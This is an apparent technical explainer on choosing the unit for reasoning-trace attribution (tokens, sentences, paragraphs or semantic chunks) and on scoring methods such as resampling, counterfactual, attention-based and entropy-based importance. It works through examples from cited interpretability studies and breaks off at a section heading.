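# Choosing the Unit for Reasoning-Trace Attribution: Tokens, Sentences, Paragraphs or Semantic Chunks

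## How a reasoning trace is split and its parts scored

Reasoning-trace attribution is the study of which parts of a language model's written reasoning affect what the model writes afterwards, especially its final answer. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer, and it is often thousands of tokens long. (A token is a unit of text that a model processes, such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark.) The trace is usually easy to read, but a reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether a remark changed the answer. Attribution methods try to measure this and give each part of the trace an importance score.

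The analyst runs a splitter, meaning any rule or model that places boundaries in text, over a finished trace to get an ordered list of units, $u_1, \dots, u_T$. The analyst then intervenes on one unit at a time, called the source unit, for example by deleting it or having the model write a replacement. The source unit's score is how much this changes the target, which is either the answer or some later unit. Sorting the scores gives a ranking. A few methods use attention weights or gradients instead of interventions.

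A trace is split into units before scoring, and each score applies to a whole unit. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) split traces at every blank line. If this gives more than 100 pieces, they merge neighbouring ones until 100 remain, so a trace with 140 pieces becomes 60 units of one piece and 40 units of two. They merge pieces to reduce the computation needed for evaluation, not because the reasoning calls for it. Each merged unit gets a single score, which doesn't show which of its two pieces was responsible.

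### One passage, four cuts

Bogdan and Macar, whose term "thought anchors" refers to sentences that steer the rest of a trace, worked through one example in detail. The model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has to find how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. It first multiplies five hexadecimal digits by four bits and gets 20. The right answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero does not count.

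Sentence 13 of the transcript introduces another method, which is to find the decimal value and then work out how many bits it needs. Sentence 14 reads "Let's try that approach to cross-verify." Sentences 15 to 17 state that each digit stands for a power of 16, sentence 18 is "So, the number is:", and sentence 19 is the sum, from 6×16⁴ down to 6×16⁰. Here are four ways to split these seven sentences.

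| Unit | What sets the boundary | What the passage becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The model's own tokenizer | Roughly 70 to 210 units; "66666" may be several of them |
| Sentence | Sentence-ending punctuation or a line break | Seven units |
| Paragraph | A blank line | Three units (13–14, 15–18, 19), if blank lines follow 14 and 18 |
| Semantic chunk | A change of purpose | One unit: set up the conversion to decimal |

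The token count is an estimate from Bogdan and Macar, who put the number of tokens at 10 to 30 times the number of sentences. The example's blank lines are an assumption, since the published transcript numbers the sentences but does not show paragraph breaks.

Semantic chunks need the most care because the term doesn't identify a definite piece of text unless the splitter is specified. Bogdan and Macar's flowchart of this trace puts sentences 13 to 19 in one box, and they drew the boxes around sentences that receive heavy attention from later text. A different splitter could reasonably separate the decision (13–14) from the set-up (15–19). Sentence boundaries also depend on the splitter, though less so. A splitter that cuts only at full stops would join sentence 18, which ends in a colon, to the formula after it.

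### Scores from rollouts

A reasoning model picks each token partly at random, so a trace is one of many it could have written. To sample others, the analyst fixes the text up to some boundary and lets the model continue to an answer, producing a rollout. Bogdan and Macar sample 100 rollouts at each sentence. The share of rollouts that end in each answer estimates the answer distribution at that boundary. $P_i$ is the distribution just after unit $u_i$, and $P_{i-1}$ is the one just before it.

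Comparing two distributions takes a measure of distance, and the usual choice is the KL divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $a$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before sentence 13 the rollouts split 40% for answer 19 and 60% for answer 20, and that after it they split 80% and 20%. Then the divergence is 0.4·ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6·ln(0.6/0.2), which is −0.28 + 0.66, or about 0.38. If the sentence had not changed the percentages, both logarithms, and therefore the divergence, would be zero.

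Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence to 0.33, so an analysis has to use the same order throughout. If every rollout after the sentence reached 19, the second term would divide by zero, so analysts add a small constant to every count. Two samples of 100 rollouts from the same two-answer distribution will also differ by chance, with an average divergence of about 0.01, so scores near that level can't be distinguished from chance.

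**Resampling importance** is this divergence taken across a unit:

$$I_R(u_i)=D(P_{i-1}\,\|\,P_i)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's eventual answers shift once the unit is in place, but not whether the shift helps or hurts. A sentence that lowered the share of correct answers from 80% to 40% would score 0.33, which correctly marks it as important but doesn't show that it did harm. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses a signed alternative from reinforcement learning called the advantage, which is roughly the expected success after a step minus the expected success before it. The advantage would be −0.4 for this sentence and +0.4 for one that raised the share from 40% to 80%. However, it is zero for a step that moves the model from one wrong answer to another, a shift that the KL divergence does measure.

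There is a complication with "before". Some rollouts that start just before sentence 13 will open with a paraphrase of sentence 13, and those do little to show what happens without it. **Counterfactual importance** drops them:

$$I_C(u_i)=D\big(P_{i-1}(\cdot \mid u_i' \not\approx u_i)\,\|\,P_i\big)$$

Here $u_i'$ is the unit the model wrote in place of $u_i$, and the condition keeps only replacements that differ in meaning from $u_i$. The score measures how much the answers depend on the unit's content, given that the model might have said something else. In the example, suppose 40 of the 100 earlier rollouts open with a paraphrase of $u_i$, and 28 of those reach the answer 19. Only 12 of the other 60 reach it, so the filtered distribution is 20% to 80%, and the score rises from 0.38 to 0.83 on the same rollouts.

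To judge difference in meaning, Bogdan and Macar's implementation turns both sentences into vectors with a small embedding model and keeps the pair if their cosine similarity is below 0.8. The model reads at most 256 tokens, which is plenty for a sentence but possibly too few for a long chunk. The estimate gets noisy when fewer than about ten replacements pass this filter. The splitter must also find where the replacement ends in each rollout, which is trivial for sentences but may require running a language model over every rollout for semantic chunks.

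**Forced-answer importance** is an older and cheaper relative. The analyst interrupts the model at each boundary and makes it answer at once, which gives a distribution $F_i$ in place of $P_i$:

$$I_F(u_i)=D(F_{i-1}\,\|\,F_i)$$

Forcing an answer right after a unit measures how much that unit changes the answer the model could give at that point. The choice between a forced answer and a rollout matters for sentence 13, where the model says it will do a calculation but does none of it. A forced answer right after that sentence can draw on the plan but on no new arithmetic, whereas a rollout gives the model time to carry out the plan.

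Analysts can also use rollouts to score how much one unit (the source) affects another (the target). The score is how often a sentence close in meaning to the target appears in rollouts that keep the source, minus how often one appears in rollouts that resample the source.

Under these definitions, sentence scores don't determine paragraph scores. Suppose the first sentence of a two-sentence paragraph moves the answers from 50–50 to 80–20, and the second, which expresses doubt about the first, moves them back to 50–50. Resampling importance is 0.22 for the first sentence and 0.19 for the second, but exactly zero for the paragraph, because the answer distribution is the same at its end as at its start. All three scores are correct, since the sentence scores measure the separate shifts and the paragraph score measures their combined effect.

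### Scores with the trace held fixed

Rollouts take a lot of compute. A trace of 100 units has 101 boundaries, so running 100 rollouts at each one produces 10,100 continuations. The remaining methods leave the written trace as it is and use forward passes, which run the model once over existing text without generating more.

The **leave-one-out score** asks how much less likely a later stretch of text becomes when one earlier unit is missing. Wei and colleagues compute it by deletion. For a target unit $u_t$, let $S_t$ be the log probability the model gives to the tokens of $u_t$, averaged over those tokens so that long targets do not get large scores for their length alone. Then

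$$L(u_i \to u_t)=S_t(\text{full trace})-S_t(\text{trace without }u_i)$$

The scores are the coefficients of a linear regression in which each earlier unit is either present or absent. When units are deleted only one at a time and the coefficients aren't penalized, each coefficient is the difference that deleting the unit makes. The regression adds information once the analyst also deletes units in pairs. One pass per deleted unit is enough to measure its effect on every target. Source units can also come from the prompt.

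A span of reasoning can also be scored by its effect on the answer. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization*, mask a span $u_i$ and score it by how much the probability of the answer $a$ drops, $P(a \mid \text{trace}) - P(a \mid \text{trace with } u_i \text{ masked})$.

Masking can also mean something more specific than taking words out. When a model processes a token it draws on earlier tokens through attention, a set of weights that sum to one. Bogdan and Macar suppress all attention to the source sentence and leave its text in place. They then compare the model's predictions for each next token with and without the suppression:

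$$M(u_i \to u_t)=\frac{1}{|u_t|}\sum_{j \in u_t} D\big(p_j\,\|\,p_j^{\setminus i}\big)$$

Here $p_j$ is the usual prediction at position $j$, $p_j^{\setminus i}$ is the prediction with $u_i$ suppressed, and $|u_t|$ is the number of tokens in the target. Some versions take the logarithm of each divergence before averaging. The suppression score measures the change in the model's full distribution over possible next tokens, while the deletion score covers only the tokens it actually wrote. Both interventions are somewhat artificial. Deletion shifts the position of all later text and can merge tokens where the remaining text is joined, and suppression puts the model in a state that did not occur in training.

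When the rest of the trace is held fixed, repeated information can lower the score of each sentence that contains it. In the base-16 transcript, sentences 32 and 33 both contain the decimal value 419,430, which sentence 35 uses. If the analyst deletes only one of them, the model can still copy the number from the other, so each may score close to zero for its effect on sentence 35. If the splitter puts both sentences in one chunk, the analyst deletes both copies together, and the chunk may score high.

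**Attention received** needs no intervention. It is the average attention that later units pay to the source unit:

$$R(u_i)=\frac{1}{|J_i|}\sum_{t\in J_i}\bar{A}(u_t,u_i)$$

$\bar{A}(u_t,u_i)$ is the mean attention weight from the tokens of $u_t$ to those of $u_i$, and $J_i$ is the set of later units included in the score. The score measures attention to a unit, which is weaker evidence of its influence than a change in output. A model has many attention heads, components that each compute their own weights, and Bogdan and Macar average over "receiver heads", which concentrate on a few sentences. They exclude the four sentences right after $u_i$ from $J_i$ because nearby text gets attention simply for being near. Excluding four paragraphs would skip much more text. *ATTNPO* (2026) uses a narrower window, scoring reasoning steps by the attention they get from selected heads while the model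 writes its final solution.

**Gradient attribution** asks how sensitive the output is to each input token. The version in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) is integrated gradients. It moves the input in small steps from an uninformative baseline $x'$ to the real text $x$ and adds up the gradients of the output $f$ along the way. For token $n$, with simple summing over the unit as the plainest way to pool:

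$$G_n=(x_n-x'_n)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_n}\,d\alpha, \qquad G(u_i)=\sum_{n\in u_i}G_n$$

A unit's attribution value measures the share of the output's change from the baseline that comes from that unit. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* combines the token values in each segment into two scores, strength and direction consistency, and rescales the strengths across all segments in the trace. Moving a boundary elsewhere in the trace can therefore change a segment's rescaled strength even if the segment's text stays the same.

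Attention and gradient methods produce a raw score for every token however the trace is split, so the split only determines how those scores are pooled. An analyst can therefore re-split the trace with almost no extra computation, and if the scores are summed, a paragraph's score equals the total of its sentences' scores. Deletion and rollout methods generally require new measurements for each new split.

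### What counts as a change of ranking

Two rankings from the same split are easy to compare because they order the same items. The measure in *ATTNPO* is typical. It takes every pair of one essential and one redundant step and counts how often the essential step scores higher. A direct rank correlation between rankings from different splits makes no sense because they share few, if any, items. For example, a list of seven sentences and a list of three paragraphs have at most one or two items in common.

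Before comparing the two lists, the analyst has to convert them to the same units of text. Where the units nest, as sentences usually do inside paragraphs, one way is to pool the sentence scores into paragraph scores and compare those with scores computed directly for each paragraph. The ranking has changed if two paragraphs swap order between the lists. But the pooling rule can cause a swap by itself. Suppose one paragraph contains sentences 13 and 14, scored 0.9 and 0.1, and the next contains sentences 15 to 18, scored 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. Taking each paragraph's highest sentence score ranks the first paragraph higher, by 0.9 to 0.4, but summing the scores ranks the second higher, by 1.5 to 1.0.

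When semantic chunks cross paragraph breaks, their scores can't be pooled into paragraph scores. The analyst can instead give every token the score of its unit and check whether the two splits put the same tokens in, say, the top fifth. A third approach compares the rankings by their effect on the model. It removes the top-ranked units one after another and plots the fall in the target's log probability as a perturbation curve. Wei and colleagues remove up to 20% of the earlier units in this way. A comparison between splits should set the limit as a number of tokens, because a fifth of the sentences and a fifth of the paragraphs can contain very different amounts of text.

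## Scoring single tokens

A model generates one token at a time, so the token is the smallest unit an analyst can score. Token scores can show the exact word at which the likely answer changes, whereas a sentence score only compares the answers before and after the sentence.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 a film question whose correct answer is Robin Tunney. The model sets out to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972, and Robin Tunney is the most common answer among its rollouts until it names someone. Once it writes "Mia", the rollouts converge on Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. The whole sentence would also get a high score, but that score wouldn't show that the name changed the answer and the date did not. Bigelow and colleagues call "Mia" a forking token, meaning that replacing it with a likely alternative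 would lead to a very different outcome.

### Resampling at every token

The method starts from a base path, which is the text the model writes when it always takes the most probable next token. At each position in the base path, Bigelow and colleagues list up to ten tokens that the model might have written there and drop any with a probability below 5%. They sample 30 completions after each remaining token, and a second language model extracts the final answer from every completion. This gives an answer distribution $o_{t,w}$ for each token $w$ that could have stood at position $t$. Weighting these by the probabilities of the tokens gives one distribution per position:

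$$o_t=\sum_w p(w\mid x_{<t})\;o_{t,w}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, $o_t$ is the answer distribution just before the model writes the token at $t$, and $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution just after it writes token $w$ there. The resampling importance of the token actually written is the KL divergence between these two distributions. In an example with invented numbers, the model would write "Robin" with probability 0.4 and "Mia" with probability 0.6, and 90% of completions after "Robin" end with Tunney, compared with 5% after "Mia". Tunney's share before the token is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 39%, and it falls to 5% once the model has written "Mia".

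The paper also weights each completion by its probability. This is questionable because sampling already makes probable completions more common, so the weighting counts their probability twice. A plain average over the samples would estimate the expected outcome.

To find forks automatically, Bigelow and colleagues reduce each $o_t$ to a single number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the text, and look for sudden jumps. Their change-point model cuts this series into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates the probability of a break at each token. Because the lines can slope, slow drift doesn't count as a fork. They conclude that a text contains a change point if having at least one is more than nine times as probable as having none.

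Using the distance from the start can miss a fork if the rollouts begin on answer A and later switch from B to C, because the distance from A can stay the same. The model also found too many breaks in texts where little changed, since the software rescales each series, which magnifies small fluctuations. Bigelow and colleagues added a little artificial noise to suppress the extra breaks.

Change points cover only what happens along the base path. Their survival analysis covers the alternatives that the model didn't take. At each position they add up the probability of every token that would move the answer distribution more than a set distance away from the one after the base-path token. This sum is the hazard, $h_t$, and the usual formula for the chance of getting through all $T$ positions without a fork is

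$$S(T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$$

Small hazards add up over many tokens. If the hazard is 1% at each of 150 tokens, the chance of avoiding every fork is $0.99^{150}$, or about 22%.

Bigelow and colleagues ran both analyses on 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

| Task | Texts with a change point | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (track a coin) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (join the last letters of names) | 63% | 0.30 |
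| AQuA (maths, multiple choice) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k (maths word problems) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (linked factual questions) | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze (write a story with a given ending) | 7% | 0.27 |

The correlation between the two columns is about zero across all the texts. CoinFlip, for example, has no change points but low survival. An analyst who reports "forking tokens" therefore has to say which definition they used.

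The high figure for LastLetter also needs careful reading, because many of its change points come where the model writes out its final answer, and a token that states the answer obviously settles it. Other cases are more informative. In a physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct option, and then gave the result as 9.8. At that point it had a 54% chance of writing "9" and a 29% chance of writing "8". In a GSM8k problem, the fork was an opening parenthesis before a remark that the solution didn't need. The most likely answer was $3,528 with the parenthesis and $504 with the word "by" in its place, though the correct answer was 21. A token's probability had almost no correlation with the probability of a change point there, so forks were not simply improbable tokens that sent the model off course.

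These results are from 2024 and come from GPT-3.5, which wrote short answers and was not trained to reason at length. Informal runs on a Qwen3 reasoning model suggest that similar jumps occur in longer traces. In one run, the success rate rose from about 30% to about 80% as the model wrote down a correct anatomical fact, whose first word had only a 14% chance of appearing. The person who did these runs used 20 rollouts per token, picked the examples by hand and claims no rigorous findings.

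### Tokens after which a solution fails

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 rollouts after every token of a wrong solution to find the token after which the model almost never reaches the right answer. They define this critical token as the first one after which no rollout is correct and the success rate stays below 5% at every later token. In their main example the critical token is "owed", and the model is far more likely to solve the problem if it writes "paid" instead.

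Lin and colleagues found a critical token in all 100 of the wrong solutions they took from the MATH dataset and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K, all written by a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The definition nearly guarantees this result, because every wrong solution reaches a point where no rollout can succeed, at the latest when it states its answer. The replacement test is more convincing, because the definition requires only that the success rate falls to zero and doesn't determine how high it was beforehand. When they blocked the critical token and let the model choose another, about 30% of single attempts succeeded, and the model solved over 90% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts.

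The critical token differed from the token that human annotators had marked as the error in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH ones, so finding the first false statement in a trace is a poor substitute for scoring its tokens. On MATH, the critical token came before the marked error in 56 cases and after it in 31. A model can therefore be likely to reach a wrong answer before it writes anything false, and it can also make a mistake from which some rollouts still recover.

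Other methods avoid running dozens of rollouts at every token. The search in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the chance of success at both ends of a stretch of text. If the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, it splits the stretch and repeats the comparison on the parts, until it reaches single tokens. This takes much less compute when forks are rare, but it misses shifts that cancel out within a stretch, because the estimates at the two ends then match.

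*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a simpler test on correct solutions. It replaces a token with each of its likely alternatives, lets the model continue by always picking the most probable next token, and marks the original token as critical if none of the alternatives leads to the correct answer. Each alternative gets only one continuation, so the test can't distinguish a token that always matters from one that matters only in those particular continuations.

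### Entropy as a shortcut

Some methods avoid generating text altogether and use the model's uncertainty about its next token as a sign of importance. The usual measure is entropy:

$$H_t=-\sum_w p(w\mid x_{<t})\,\ln p(w\mid x_{<t})$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain what comes next and about 0.69 when the probability is split evenly between two tokens. It is calculated at each position in the text, so the same word can have high entropy in one place and low entropy in another.

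Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition maths problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy were words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which connect one piece of reasoning to the next. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", although they didn't test whether each one changed the answer.

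Their evidence comes from interventions on high-entropy tokens as a group. Making the model's choices less random at these tokens lowered its scores more than doing so at the remaining tokens. Part of this gap is expected, since half of all tokens are already near-certain and have almost no randomness to remove. They also trained models by reinforcement learning on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. This matched training on all tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model and beat it by 11 points on the AIME 2025 maths competition for a 32-billion-parameter model, while training on the other 80% did much worse. High-entropy positions are evidently useful for training, but these experiments don't test whether a particular "however" changed the answer in its trace.

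A short calculation shows what entropy can establish. Let $p$ be the probability of the token that the model wrote, $P_t$ the answer distribution after it, and $Q$ the average distribution after the alternatives. The distribution before the token is a mixture of the two, so

$$P_{t-1}-P_t=(1-p)\,(Q-P_t)$$

Writing a token with probability $p$ can't change any answer's share by more than $1-p$. If the entropy is below 0.01, the most probable token has a probability above 99.8%, so writing it can't move any answer's share by more than 0.2 percentage points. Low entropy therefore rules out any sizeable resampling importance for the most probable token. Counterfactual importance doesn't have this limit because it uses only the rollouts with a different token, but there would be almost none at such positions. High entropy doesn't show that a token is important, because the alternatives may lead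 to the same answers, in which case $Q$ equals $P_t$ and the difference is zero.

Research on high-entropy tokens also suggests that high entropy alone doesn't show that a token marks a choice about where the reasoning goes next. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens in planning phrases had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others reflected only variation in wording or in the details of a calculation. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) argues that a single entropy value mixes choices about scaffolding, the direction of the reasoning and content. It cites an experiment by Candussio and colleagues in which pruning traces by entropy no longer did better than random pruning once they controlled for formatting and numbers. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection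 for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens mark points where the reasoning could branch or only a model's uncertainty, for example on a task it hasn't learned well.

Entropy is most useful for deciding where to run rollouts. It can exclude about half the tokens in a trace with almost no extra compute, but it ranks the rest poorly.

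### What token scores cost

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 traces on hard maths problems, averaging 4,208 tokens or 144.2 sentences each. At 100 rollouts per boundary, scoring every token of an average trace takes about 420,800 rollouts, about 29 times the 14,420 needed to score every sentence.

Rollouts are also long, averaging about 2,100 tokens if each is about as long as the text it replaces. Scoring one trace by token then requires generating about 885 million tokens, compared with 30 million by sentence. With either unit, a trace twice as long requires generating four times as many tokens, since both the number of boundaries and the length of the rollouts double. Bigelow and colleagues needed only about a million tokens per text in 2024, or roughly $2, but their texts were short and they used 30 completions per alternative.

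Skipping near-certain tokens would cut the number of rollouts by about half if such tokens are as common in other models as in Qwen3-8B. Scoring the remaining tokens would still take about 210,000 rollouts per trace, nearly 15 times as many as scoring sentences.

### Noise and the number of units

Even 420,800 rollouts give noisy scores, because each boundary gets only 100 of them. At that sample size, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/100}$, or 5 percentage points. The change across a token is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 7 points.

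With thousands of tokens, some of these differences will be large by chance. If accuracy were 50% throughout a trace of 4,208 tokens and no token had any effect, the largest measured change would still be around 27 points. With 144 sentences it would be around 20 points, so using sentences reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Distinguishing a real 10-point fork from chance among 4,208 tokens would take about 720 rollouts per boundary, or about three million for the trace.

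Gradual changes are even harder to detect token by token. If a 29-token sentence raises accuracy by 30 points and each token contributes equally, each token adds about one point. The sentence's score stands out from the noise, but none of the token scores do.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the change in the answer distribution from one token to the next is noise. They took 200 samples for each alternative token at every position in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 per alternative for two questions. With that many samples, most of the jitter disappeared, and the distributions were flat or drifted slowly except for sudden changes at a few forks. The gap between independent estimates of the same distribution shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as expected if sampling were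 the only source of variation. Some of the jaggedness in the 30-sample curves from 2024 was therefore probably noise.

Real forks are rare, so neighbouring tokens mostly have the same answer distribution and an analyst can pool their rollouts. *Forking Fast* first detects change points, then averages only between them to avoid blurring the forks. With 30 samples at every fourth token, this was as accurate as using 3.3 times as many samples without smoothing, but it was slightly less accurate than the raw data near the largest forks.

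Wider spacing between tokens is a riskier way to save compute. Going from every fourth token to every sixteenth raised the error near forks from 0.067 to 0.159, on a scale where 1 means completely different distributions. Gaps wider than sixteen tokens barely increased the error further, which indicates that the analysis was already missing the fork.

These results cover two 8-billion-parameter models and short multiple-choice answers. Bigelow and colleagues resampled their one reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, only at sentence boundaries because its traces were much longer. So the evidence that most single tokens have no effect comes from a model that writes short solutions.

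To guard against chance results, an analyst can choose the highest-scoring tokens from one set of rollouts and measure them again with a fresh set. The new scores will usually be lower, since random error will have raised some of the original top scores. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) looks for tokens where the chance of success drops by a statistically significant amount. It rejects a fixed cut-off for the size of the drop as statistically unreliable.

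### Objections to tokens

Tokenizers split words and numbers without regard to meaning. The uncertain tokens in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) include "frac", "sqrt" and "left", which are pieces of math formatting commands. A number may take up several tokens. Its first digit can then get a high score while the rest get almost nothing, because the first digit largely determines the others.

Scoring single tokens makes sense for rollout methods because the model chooses its text one token at a time. In the physics example, the choice between 9.8 and 8.9 depended on one digit. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) branches a solution at uncertain tokens, and on competition maths problems the most common branching tokens were variables, digits and operators. On one set of problems, 83% of the branching points fell inside or right after a key step. An analyst can score the digit and then report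 the number that contains it. This reasoning doesn't apply to deletion, because removing a single digit or half a command leaves broken text, and the model's reaction to broken text is weak evidence of what the removed piece contributed.

High entropy at a token may reflect only a choice between synonyms, such as "so" and "thus". *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2026) calls this "the trap of synonyms" and combines entropy with keywords to divide traces into segments. The problem rules out ranking tokens by entropy alone. Rollouts largely avoid it, because if both synonyms lead to the same distribution of answers, the token scores close to zero.

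The most serious objection is that later text can restore what a changed token removed. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that reasoning models often regenerate a key idea after an edit, so that a removed sentence reappears later. Single words presumably reappear even more easily than whole sentences.

Rollouts continue to the final answer, so they account for any repair the model makes after a token is replaced. If the model repairs the change and the answers stay the same, the token gets a low score. That score correctly reflects the token choice's effect on the answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is independent of the idea the token helps express. To test that, an analyst has to keep the idea out of the entire trace, as *Thought Branches* does with a stricter version of counterfactual importance. Replacing one token can't do this, so the analyst needs a unit large enough to hold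 the whole idea.

### When tokens are the right unit

Single tokens are a good unit for finding exactly where a solution committed to something, such as the digit, name or operator that sent it towards a wrong answer. They also suit texts short enough to test at every position, and training methods that need a single token to change. For example, the search in *Phi-4 Technical Report* produces pairs of texts that differ only in the next token, which is good in one and bad in the other. Gradient methods score every token anyway, although sums of these scores over longer units tend to be higher.

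For a long trace, it makes more sense to score the sentences first and then test tokens only in the few that matter. Testing every token in five sentences of average length takes about 14,500 more rollouts at 100 per boundary, which only doubles the number needed for the sentence scores alone. But as with the Phi-4 search, opposite shifts inside a sentence can cancel, and the analyst then has no reason to look there.

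## Scoring sentences

A sentence is usually long enough to state a plan, a fact or one step of a calculation, and a trace has far fewer sentences than tokens to score. Bogdan and colleagues chose the sentence as their unit for these reasons. They argue that sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to mix several reasoning steps. Researchers who study how a model produces a single token break the computation into intermediate states and examine how these connect. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that sentences can play the same role in a reasoning trace.

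The argument is plausible, but none of their experiments tests it by also scoring the same traces by token, paragraph or chunk. The closest they come is a classifier that predicts a sentence's role, such as planning or computation, from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens, and the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect and each role has equal weight. A sentence's role is therefore fairly easy to detect from its activations, but the same might be true of a paragraph's. Slides on *Thought Branches* from March 2026 still list "Unit of analysis?" among the difficulties of interpreting reasoning models.

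### Which sentences score highest

Bogdan and colleagues resampled 20 traces written by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten problems in the MATH dataset. GPT-4o labelled each sentence with one of eight roles. Computation was the most common role (32.7% of sentences), followed by recalling facts (20.1%), planning (15.5%) and managing uncertainty (14.0%), which includes backtracking.

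Planning and uncertainty sentences had higher counterfactual importance than computation and fact sentences, but computation sentences had the highest forced-answer importance. These results are consistent if a plan largely determines which calculation follows. A finished calculation changes what the model can answer right away, so it gets a high forced-answer score. But once the plan is in place, most rollouts will do the same calculation anyway, so including that sentence has little effect on their final answers. Which sentences rank as important therefore depends on the score, even when the unit is fixed.

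Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern for counterfactual importance in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which they tested on the same ten problems. The pattern is therefore less likely to be specific to one model, although ten maths problems are limited evidence for claims about reasoning in general. Planning sentences tend to come at different points in a trace from computation sentences, so position could account for part of the difference in their importance.

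Sentence 13 of the base-16 trace, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal, has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. The expected accuracy of the rollouts fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 as the model settled on 20 bits, then rose sharply at sentence 13. Forcing an immediate answer does not reveal this reversal at all. A chunk that ran from sentence 6 to sentence 13 would combine the fall with the rise and could easily score lower than sentence 13 alone.

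Bogdan and colleagues print five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13, and three of them led to a wrong answer. One of the three did so even though it begins with the first digit and gives its binary form as 0110, which includes the leading zero that makes 20 wrong. One of the two successful replacements proposes converting the number to decimal, which is nearly what sentence 13 proposes, so the meaning filter should remove it.

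By the end of sentence 73, every rollout reaches the answer 19, so all later sentences score zero for their effect on it, even those used for checking.

### Effects of one sentence on another

Scores between pairs of sentences show how the sentences in a trace are connected, but a high score is easy to misread. In another of the 20 traces, the model counts how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It answers 89 instead of 90 because it counts 48 fours in the units place when there are 49.

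Sentence 64 of this trace remarks that the difference seems large. Keeping it, rather than replacing it in rollouts, raises the probability of each of five later checking sentences by 0.25 to 0.32. Sentence 83, which proposes rechecking the hundreds place, raises the probability of sentence 86 by 0.43. Sentence 86 confirms the result and turns to the tens place. These are some of the strongest links that Bogdan and colleagues report for the trace. But the mistake is in the units place, which neither sentence 83 nor sentence 86 checks. The scores correctly show that the sentences shaped what the model wrote next, but they don't measure whether the checking was useful.

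Attention suppression can also pick out different sentences than rollouts do. In the base-16 trace, its strongest links run from sentence 12, which introduces a check of the first answer, to sentence 43, which points out a discrepancy, and sentence 66, which explains it. Other links run from sentence 32, which states the decimal value, to the later recheck of that value. Sentence 13, which matters most for the answer, isn't in any of the listed links.

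Across the 20 traces, Bogdan and colleagues compared each sentence's receiver-head score with its average effect on later sentences. The mean rank correlation was 0.22 when they measured the effect by resampling and 0.19 when they measured it by attention suppression. A rank correlation is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The resampling correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, so the agreement is real but weak. At 0.22, one ranking accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Noise in the rollouts lowers the correlation somewhat, and the effects of position on attention would too.

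Some of the disagreement is related to the sentences' roles. Self-checking sentences get a lot of attention from receiver heads but have low counterfactual importance. This makes sense if the model often attends to its earlier checks and those checks usually confirm an answer it would have given anyway.

An experiment that disabled attention heads gives modest support for using receiver heads to score sentences. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B normally solved 64% of a set of problems. With 512 of its 1,920 heads disabled, it solved 28% when those were receiver heads and 37% when they were control heads from the same layers. With 256 heads disabled, it solved 49% and 53%, which are too close to tell apart. Receiver heads do seem to matter more than other heads for reasoning, but this doesn't show that the sentences they attend to are the ones that matter for the answer.

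*Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes* repeated several of these methods on legal reasoning and found little overlap between their importance scores. It contrasts this with high correlations in the original work, but the correlations above are around 0.2, so the two sets of results may be closer than it suggests. The replication also used different models for different methods, which alone could lower the overlap.

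### A filter calibrated for sentences

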